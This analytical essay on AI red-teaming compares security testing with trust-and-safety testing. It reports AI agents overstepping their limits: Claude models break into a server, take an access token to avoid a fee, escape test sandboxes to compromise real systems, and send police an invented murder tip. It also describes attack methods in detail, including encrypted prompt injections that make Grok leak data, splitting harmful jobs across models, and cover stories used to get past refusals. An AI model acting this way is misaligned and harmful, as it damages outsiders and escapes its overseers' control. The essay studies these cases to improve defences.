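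Removing content after a complaint may also be an inadequate substitute for testing. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled reports of illegal hate and terrorist material, even though X's response times had improved. That is a different kind of content, but the same company moderates it.

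The law may partly settle who should test for such harm, because a company that faces fines and damages for a harm has a reason to look for it, whether or not its security team calls it a vulnerability. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a US federal judge declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok.

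### Harm that no single report can prove

Unlike the people in the Grok images, who could point to an image, someone whom an AI system treats unfairly because of her sex or race may have no evidence of it. Suppose an assistant sorts job applications and recommends 50% of the men and 45% of the women for interview, although the two groups are equally qualified. A woman who is turned down can't tell from her own result whether she was treated unfairly, because the assistant also turns down half the men. But among 100,000 female applicants, 5,000 fewer are recommended than would be at the men's rate.

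To detect a gap of this size, a tester needs a large sample. The usual calculation for each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

To limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% (a z-value of 1.96) and have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap in rejection rates (a z-value of 0.84), the tester needs about 3,100 applications in total. A bounty hunter who submitted one unfair rejection could not prove that a gap existed, even if she were right.

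To check for gender bias, a tester can submit the same application twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's. If only the woman's version fails, the pair resembles a proof of concept, but it can only suggest that something is wrong. The assistant may give different answers to identical applications, or the next pair may favour the woman. A claim that the assistant disadvantages women needs many pairs whose results consistently favour men.

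Security testers have good reason to leave testing for discrimination to others. A statistician with access to the company's records is better placed to find it than a penetration tester, and much better placed than an outsider who sees one result at a time, but the company still has to appoint the statistician. Discrimination is not a marginal problem, since together with toxic content it accounted for about a quarter of the incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with companies' disclosure policies.

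Some harms don't appear in a system's output. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates the immediate output (first-order effects) from the longer-term results of using a system (second-order effects) and wider changes in society (third-order effects). For example, a doctor might stop checking an AI assistant's summaries of patient records because they are nearly always right. The summaries could score as high on a test as before, yet her patients would be less safe because nobody would catch the rare mistake.

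Schwartz and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for generative AI judge one question and one answer at a time, and that tasks that bring out over-reliance or harmful bias are hard to design. They propose red-teaming to find failures and field testing, in which researchers observe regular use, to find out how widespread the failures are. They don't test whether these methods would catch harm sooner. Field testing is also slow. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within a week, whereas a study of doctors' habits might outlast several versions of the model.

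Engineers can't resolve a security ticket that says users trust the assistant too much, and a queue full of such tickets would make data leaks harder to find. But a company can block a release over a problem it doesn't classify as a vulnerability. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to treat a model's personality and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, which required no change to its definition of a security flaw.

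## What trust-and-safety testing overlooks

A trust-and-safety tester typically sends a model a prompt and judges the answer against a content policy. Some attacks succeed without producing any text that the policy would forbid, so the tester records a safe result.

The weakest part of the argument is its description of the tests. OpenAI's main content score for GPT-6 Astra covers what the model does as well as what it writes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic test separately for prompt injection. So the argument applies mainly to companies that run only content tests, or to readers who take a good content score as evidence that the whole product is safe.

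### Data leaks behind an ordinary reply

In August 2026 Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa AI, showed that a web page with encrypted instructions could make Grok leak a user's data. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them, sending the data to an outside server. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), guardrails typically scan incoming material as fixed text, so they miss commands that the model decrypts later.

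A tester who read only Grok's reply might have seen an acceptable summary, because the harm was in a web request that Grok made while producing it. The tester could catch this by planting a fake secret in the conversation and checking whether the secret reached an outside server. Someone who graded only the final replies in Dziemian and colleagues' competition would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks, because most left no sign there.

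The Grok leak was a controlled demonstration, and nobody has confirmed a mass breach. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* lists the exposed data as the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from that conversation. *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, adds passwords. The passwords may come from a mix-up with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the same week, which extracted a password from a user's inbox.

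Microsoft and xAI responded differently. The security firm Varonis found a chain of Copilot flaws that began with a malicious link and planted false material in the assistant's memory. Microsoft fixed them on its own servers and gave them a CVE number, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Adversa reported the Grok leak to xAI on 3 June, directly and through xAI's bug bounty. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and the attack still worked when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on 20 August.

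Sending such leaks to a security team doesn't by itself solve the problem, because security staff can dismiss them too. Willison (2024) quoted a researcher who had reported earlier Grok flaws, including data leaks, and spent weeks answering xAI's questions about them, only for xAI to close every report as "Informational".

Utevsky's technique didn't leak data from Google's Gemini. Gemini can run short programs, as Grok can, but its programs couldn't reach outside websites, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Adversa still got Gemini to write instructions for an incendiary weapon, which its filters would normally have blocked. A content test would have failed Gemini and might have passed Grok, although only Grok had leaked data.

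A limit on network access protected Gemini's users, regardless of how the model responded to the hidden instructions. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add proper controls. Those controls also need testing. In December 2026 Cato AI Labs described three more attacks on Copilot, collectively called ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, they needed only an unopened email and a later question from the user. One of Copilot's documented defences, a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated area where it runs code, had failed. A tester working from a content policy would have had no reason to examine that block. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed all three flaws between 17 September and 15 November and that the researchers knew of no real attacks.

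### Harmful work in harmless pieces

An attacker can also avoid objectionable answers by dividing a job between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that refuses very little. The attacker gives the capable model the difficult but harmless part of the job and the weaker model the easy but harmful part.

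In one experiment, the goal was to produce working programs with deliberate security flaws. It used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases in total. A capable model wrote an ordinary solution without being told about the flaw, and a weaker model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the program worked and contained the flaw.

| Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, job split into parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
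|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% alone because it nearly always refused. Splitting the task without adding a second model helped little or made results worse, so the gains came from combining the models.

The paper's headline result, a jump from about 3% to 43%, comes from its most favourable pair, the one with Llama 2 70B. Mistral 7B could already do a quarter of the tasks alone, and its success rate roughly doubled with Claude. Mixtral gained only six points, which could be chance. As freely available models improve, they may need less help with tasks like these, and attackers may turn to capable models for harder tasks.

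Jones and colleagues found the same pattern with other tasks. Two image generators each fulfilled at most 2% of requests for nude images in unrealistic settings, such as someone eating lunch in space, but together they fulfilled 30%. Mixtral's success rate at writing scripts that break into computers rose from 11% to 22% with Claude's help. Mixtral generated related but harmless tasks, Claude solved them, and Mixtral used the solutions as examples. A fourth experiment, on tweets meant to turn people against a politician, is much less convincing because GPT-4 stood in for the people.

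The evidence has other limits. An AI model wrote the programming questions, and another graded the programs. The researchers made only a modest effort to jailbreak the capable models, and they accept that a good jailbreak might have worked better than combining models on some tasks. They argue that combining models would still work even if nobody could jailbreak the capable models.

It is debatable whether Claude failed in the programming experiment. It wrote sound code for ordinary requests, and refusing them would hurt a great many programmers to slow down a few attackers. Content testers would be right to pass those replies, but they would miss how much the replies added to what the attacker could already do, which a developer might want to know before releasing a more capable model. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations of models, and repeating the tests after release because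 any new model from any company creates new pairs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists splitting a harmful request into harmless ones as a route attackers might take.

Attackers have used a version of this method outside the laboratory. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

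The group had built a framework that broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", according to Anthropic. The framework kept track of the whole attack, but the individual copies had no access to that information. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

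Besides breaking the work into harmless pieces, the operators lied to Claude, saying that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. This is close to an ordinary jailbreak, and a tester who tried the same story before release might have found that it worked. But the tester would still have had to decide whether the resulting scan was a violation, since penetration testers make the same requests every day.

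Anthropic's account is the only detailed one, and outsiders can't check most of it. Some of it is unflattering to Anthropic's own model, Claude, which makes it more believable. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

### Faults in the surrounding software

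Sometimes the model's text is fine and the fault is in the software around it. One example is the outdated video component that Microsoft's testers exploited. Another is Grok Build, a programming assistant from xAI (now SpaceXSI). In July 2026 a security researcher reported that it was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. According to the OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), it copied whole projects to cloud storage, including their full history and any passwords in them, even when users had told it to leave certain files alone.

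A content tester could have asked Grok Build for a thousand programs and approved them all without noticing the uploads. Detecting the uploads would have required watching the network traffic, which security testers do routinely.

The uploads stopped soon after the findings became public, apparently because the company changed something on its servers. The company promised to delete all the data it had received. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that developers might still have to replace exposed passwords and keys, since deleting the data doesn't undo the exposure.

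In November, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reported another flaw in Grok Build, which leaked data from thousands of users, including the company that makes it. Later that month, *Three Israeli Studies, a String of Failures* (Kahan, 2026, in Hebrew) described tens of thousands of exposed apps and a flaw that let outsiders take over servers. The two reports may partly overlap.

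Academic research has a similar blind spot. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study a model in isolation, although companies use it as one part of a larger system. Sinha and colleagues add that attackers target the weakest part of the system, whether or not it is AI.

A trust-and-safety tester can fairly reply that server flaws are somebody else's job, but only if somebody else is doing that job.

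### Do content tests have a threat model?

Critics also object that content testers can report findings without a threat model. A tester may count a dangerous-looking answer as a failure without asking who would use it, what that person could already do, or whether there is an easier way to cause the same harm.

CSET examined 23 tools for AI red-teaming and concluded that each has a built-in threat model, set by the attacks it includes and the systems it can reach. Testers who pick a tool because it is convenient may adopt its threat model without noticing. CSET compares this to a bank that hires a red team to test its vault. The bank would give the team lockpicks and rope if it were worried about burglars, but personnel files if it were worried about someone persuading an employee to open the vault. A team with the wrong equipment may find nothing, and the bank may wrongly believe its vault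 is secure.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could do anything with it. A jailbroken answer may also be wrong. Reports rarely compare the model's help with what a motivated person could do using a search engine. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track whether their models give significant help with serious attacks, which is hard to measure without such a comparison.

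Their remedy is an experiment with three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They then calculate an uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

If 10% of people complete a task with ordinary tools and 50% complete it with the model's help, U is 5. This ratio doesn't measure how many more people succeed, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives 5. The increase is 400 people in every thousand in the first case and four in the second.

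If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small trial, an infinite U could easily be luck. Suppose researchers split 40 people evenly between the two groups and only one person succeeds. Even if the model made no difference, there is a 50% chance that this person was in the group that used it. Vaccaro and colleagues do ask for trials large enough to detect a fivefold uplift 95% of the time, but such trials can take months, and companies release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results for older models to predict the uplift of new ones from cheaper tests.

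Testing people on real dangerous tasks would be unethical, so researchers have to use safe substitutes, and a person's success at a substitute may not predict success at the real task. Asking a model a list of forbidden questions is a crude measure, but it is quick and doesn't require anyone to learn to make a weapon.

The criticism about easier routes draws on older research into attacks on machine learning. Many academic attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would shift a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that abundant evidence showed real attackers using simple tactics instead, and that security staff had therefore given defences against the academic attacks a low priority.

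*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats an earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade such software. Outsiders normally can't calculate gradients because they can't see inside the model. One of the eight lessons in Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* is that testers don't need gradients to break an AI system.

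This supports only part of the case against content testing. Apruzzese and colleagues were criticising researchers who devise mathematical attacks, and they published within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Many trust-and-safety testers use simple tactics, such as typing ordinary sentences and inventing cover stories. The spies who told Claude they worked for a security firm did the same. The finding is a stronger criticism of automated tests that optimise strange strings of characters, and of any test that ignores attackers who never need a jailbreak.

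### What attackers have done since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the methods were old. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that programmers had left in the code. A group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence relied heavily on phishing and fake software updates. Anthropic argues that AI's ability to invent new exploits gets too much attention, and that the greater danger is that it makes every stage of an attack faster and cheaper.

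The same cases show that simple methods can become much more powerful with AI. The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer did. A tester who dismissed phishing and malware as things attackers could already produce would have missed that AI made this work faster. However, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse.

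A broader sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This is evidence for content tests, since a tester can find malware in a single reply. But the sample includes only people who were caught using Claude, so it leaves out attackers who used another model or none, and those whose requests looked too ordinary to attract attention.

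### Patterns of use

Trust-and-safety teams grade answers and also watch accounts for signs of abuse. Such monitoring exposed the 2025 espionage campaign. The individual jobs looked legitimate, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and warning the targets.

A pattern of requests can reveal an attacker even when no single prompt does. Suppose an automated filter flags 1% of an ordinary programmer's requests and 3% of an attacker's. An investigator could learn very little from one flag, but over 1,000 requests the programmer would collect about 10 flags and the attacker about 30. If the team investigated every account with 25 or more, it would catch about 85% of such attackers and investigate fewer than one programmer in 10,000, assuming that flags are independent of each other. Real flags tend to cluster,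 so flag counts would separate the two groups less cleanly.

Monitoring starts only after release, and in the espionage case some intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic stopped them. Attackers can also hide by using someone else's account. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Misuse that combines models is even harder to detect. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Anthropic would have seen only requests to Claude for ordinary programs. The harmful editing happened on a freely available model, which an attacker can run on a private computer without any company monitoring it. Anthropic also does not see what its users do with a rival's model.

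The objection that a web search would supply the same text is also weaker for some kinds of content. It works for instructions, where the harm depends on what a reader does next and whether the model made that easier. But a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it harms that person even if another program could have made the same picture. One of CSET's example threat models describes this case, with a malicious user, an image editor, and mental and social harm to the person shown.

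## When an agent does damage nobody asked for

The spies who used Claude Code meant to break into other organisations. An agent can also damage other people's systems while doing an authorised task for its own developer, even when no outsider has hijacked it and no user has asked for anything forbidden. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed such cases in 2026.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude models had taken on real websites and servers. The examples below come from a detailed summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic* (2026), and from other press accounts.

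| Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server | Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's research tool, so it broke into the server through a faulty script |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder |
| Getting round a token or a fee | Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying |
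| Evading limits on its web-fetching tool | Claude used services that shorten web addresses |

The database case happened during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, so the problem also occurred outside tests. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests, where the models were supposed to have no internet access, and then moved to tests that give Claude access on purpose. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether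 such actions occur once in a hundred runs or once in a million.

In the police case, Haiku's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, Haiku wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named there, though the page contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

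Haiku sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), though Anthropic's note gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it, 72 of 81 days, passed before Anthropic found the tip. The tip had landed in spam and never reached a detective, but the police didn't explain why, so this may have been luck.

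Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. This explains the university server and the unpaid fee, but not the tip, because Haiku faced no obstacle there. Anthropic thinks Haiku was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works. Its new blocking tool stopped every case in the disclosure, although success on known cases is weak evidence about new ones. The shutdown also makes it harder to grade Claude on real tasks, which is why some tests had internet access, and customers' agents will still use real websites.

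### Agents outside their test environments

The more serious cases happened in cybersecurity tests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models exploited flaws in their test environments to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Willison (2026) wrote that the model was trying to get the answers to the test it was taking.

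Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own logs and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. In September it reported that a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no other case as severe. Claude did the detailed reading for that search, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model recognises another's misconduct.

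All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

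Something similar happened when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, although the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

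Accounts of the cause differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concludes that no model decided to break out, and that the environment accidentally misled the model. Anthropic had said much the same in July, describing the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

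Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. The Next Web's explanation accounts for how the models got online in Anthropic's tests, but not for what Mythos 5 did afterwards. It also doesn't fit the OpenAI case, in which the models broke through a barrier.

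### The European Commission's response

The Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

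It isn't clear that the EU's AI Act applies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind. If they are right, the Act may not cover a test that breaks into the computer of someone who has no part in the research.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Faisal. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

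### The false tip under each definition

A security tester would look for a crossed boundary and find none. The police form accepts tips from anyone, the website worked as its makers intended, and the police saw no sign of a breach. Haiku hadn't exceeded its permissions either, because its instructions allowed it to use forms.

A trust-and-safety tester who checked the text against a content policy would probably pass it, because it is polite and contains nothing forbidden. The police would welcome the same words from a real witness. To recognize the harm, the tester would have to know that the claim was invented and that Haiku had sent it to somebody. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty lists harmful actions by agents, so a similar report about one of OpenAI's agents might qualify, but that is one company's rule for agents rather than a definition from either profession.

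The university case looks easier because it involves an ordinary vulnerability, a flaw in the university's script that lets a visitor run commands on its server. A security tester can close the finding once the university's staff have repaired the script, even though Claude may do the same thing to the next server.

Severity is no clearer, because several CVSS questions are about what an attacker needs, and here there was no attacker. If an analyst ignored that and counted the tip as a partial loss of integrity in the police records, the incident would score 5.3, or medium. Another analyst might reason that anybody may send the police a tip, true or false, and record no loss, which would give a score of 0.

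Trust-and-safety testers would first ask how severe the harm is. A false lead can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, though this one did neither. Prevalence is harder to estimate, because the usual method starts from the number of users, and the people at risk here may never have used Claude. The estimate should start instead from the number of pages agents visit. Suppose that one page in 100,000 has a form on which a false entry could hurt someone, and that an agent submits half of those it finds. A million visits would produce about five harmful submissions, but a test on 1,000 random pages would have only a 0.5% chance of producing one.

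Neither profession's idea of a successful test fits this case. No client had agreed on an objective that the tip would reach, so it didn't prove a path to one, and there was no attack whose success rate could be measured. A tester could count the runs in which an agent does something unintended, as the AI Security Institute did, but the grader then has to know what was intended. A grader who relied on Haiku's written instructions might have passed the run, and a score based on completed tasks could have counted it as a success.

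### The agent as a careless insider

Security teams already plan for damage done by someone with legitimate access, which they call the insider threat. Sinha and colleagues suggested it as the nearest equivalent to a misaligned model. Companies expect some employees to misuse their access or be careless with it, so they give each person only the access the job requires, keep logs, and require a second person's approval for risky steps. A penetration tester can check these controls by starting with an ordinary employee's account and trying to get beyond its intended access.

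The controls work without anyone establishing a motive, which is a great advantage with a model. If Anthropic had blocked Haiku from submitting forms to outside websites, the tip would not have been sent, whatever produced it. A daily check of submitted forms might have found it the next morning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a move in this direction, a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

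In the four incidents of 2026, the agents were more like careless contractors than the traitors that the word "insider" can suggest. The Jerusalem Post used the phrase "insider-style misconduct" for simulations in 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. SecurityWeek reported that in the January incident, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else, and none of it addressed whether the model had permission.

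Monitoring that relies on an agent's own account of its work may also miss the problem. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

The comparison is weakest on common sense. An employer doesn't write a rule against inventing murder tips, because nearly everyone already knows not to. Access controls can't supply that knowledge, and an agent whose job requires submitting some forms still has to judge which ones it should submit. Insider controls also mainly protect the employer, whereas the damage here fell on outsiders.

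### People outside the conversation

Trust and safety is better at explaining why the tip was wrong, because the profession already deals with harm to people who never used the product, such as the strangers in Grok's edited photographs. The Philadelphia police made a similar objection in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026): "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families". They also objected to an AI system presenting an invention as coming from someone who knew something about a homicide.

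A policy written from this point of view could forbid agents to give outsiders false information while posing as a person. Testers could then build imitation websites, such as a tip line, a benefits office and a doctor's booking page, and count how often an agent submits invented information. Because every page would contain a sensitive form, testers could measure in a few hundred runs behaviour that random browsing would almost never reveal.

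This approach would help less in the case of the state agency that lost a fee, because the wrong there was taking access without permission. It also can't depend on complaints, although moderation often does. The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them, and a victim who doesn't know an agent was involved has no reason to contact its maker.

### What misalignment testers found

The third group of testers studies this kind of failure. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage covered threats that come largely from a model's own actions and left out those in which people's harmful intentions are central. Much of the group's work uses simulated workplaces, where researchers watch for an agent altering records or hiding a change to code. Anthropic's researchers hope other developers and evaluators will use such cases to measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

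These testers had seen milder forms of the problem before the incidents. Anthropic had reported in its system cards, for instance, that Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that contained both signs of being simulated and signs of being real, and that could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

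It has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

Anthropic has applied the findings to its security work, but mostly after the damage was done. It now has live blocking, better-isolated test environments and requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Despite the earlier warnings in the system cards, the company had run such models in an environment open to the internet, perhaps because nobody involved knew it was open.

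There is less public evidence that trust-and-safety teams receive the findings. After the false tip, Anthropic announced the blocking tool, changes to training and more tightly managed infrastructure. All of these could reduce such behaviour without anyone writing a policy on what agents may tell the police.

Outsiders have had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has given METR, which evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight-week investigation of the four incidents. Google's AI bounty excludes alignment issues, so a member of the public who noticed a Google agent inventing a police tip would probably have to report it through the product's feedback button.

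## Should the two kinds of testing be merged?

The answer depends on what a company would merge. It could put both groups of testers on one team, collect their findings through one channel, or use one definition of a flaw. Sinha and colleagues argue for joint teams that use the methods of computer security. Other researchers would add a way to report AI flaws that don't count as vulnerabilities. Still others object that both plans leave the choice of what to test mostly to the companies that build the systems.

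### The argument for joint teams

Sinha and colleagues describe AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They rely on three premises:

1. Attackers ignore the line between a model and the software around it, and go for whichever is weaker.
2. Security already has what AI red-teaming lacks, namely rules of engagement, threat modelling, disclosure procedures and well-maintained tools.
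3. Security has absorbed new technology before, including the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

They conclude that extending security's institutions to AI would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting from scratch.

A test of ChatGPT's agent by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation supports the premise about attackers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers combined ordinary software flaws with a hijack of the agent. Under certain conditions, they could control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Separate teams for the model and the software might each have found part of this attack without seeing that the parts could be combined.

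The premise about procedures also has a good example. Researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same flaw. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they privately warn the affected companies and give them time to respond before publishing. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented Google from repeating the flaw, but they add that companies must be willing to share such findings and act on them.

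However, some serious harms, such as the flattery in GPT-4o's 2025 update, involve no attacker. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red-teaming has mainly dealt with harm to organisations, and they advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists if the client includes psychological harm in the engagement. They also advise teams to start by estimating each AI asset's business or mission value, which could give harm to users a low priority if it costs the client little.

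Sinha and colleagues also consider the objection that AI differs so much from ordinary software that adopting security's structure would hold the new field back. They reply that the vulnerabilities don't differ in kind even if the systems do, because an attacker will take any path that works. This argument is convincing for hijacked agents, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that wears down a distressed user's judgement over three weeks.

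CSET objects on more practical grounds that prompting a model and attacking a network require different skills and test environments, and that neither test can replace the other because they assess different things. Sinha and colleagues could accept both points, since they propose adding AI specialists to security teams rather than asking penetration testers to do everything. A joint team can run both kinds of test if its leader sets aside time for each.

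### The argument for reporting flaws separately

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes the term "flaw" because many serious reports of bias don't meet the definition of a vulnerability. "Flaw" is a wider term that covers unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs.

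Cattell and colleagues also assume that everyone expects a machine-learning model to make mistakes. If a spam filter misses one email, a report of it is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for new training data. A report is valuable if it describes an easy way past the filter. Some failures, though, are unacceptable even once. Someone has to decide how serious each report is, so they want an independent panel to settle disputes between finders and developers.

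The channels for reporting AI flaws are fragmented, which is now a bigger problem than a lack of channels. In August 2024 Ghosh said there was no way to report flaws such as bias (Goldman, 2024, *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*), but that was too strong even then. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. The only three systems that accepted any kind of problem with anyone's AI were databases, which can't repair the flaws they record.

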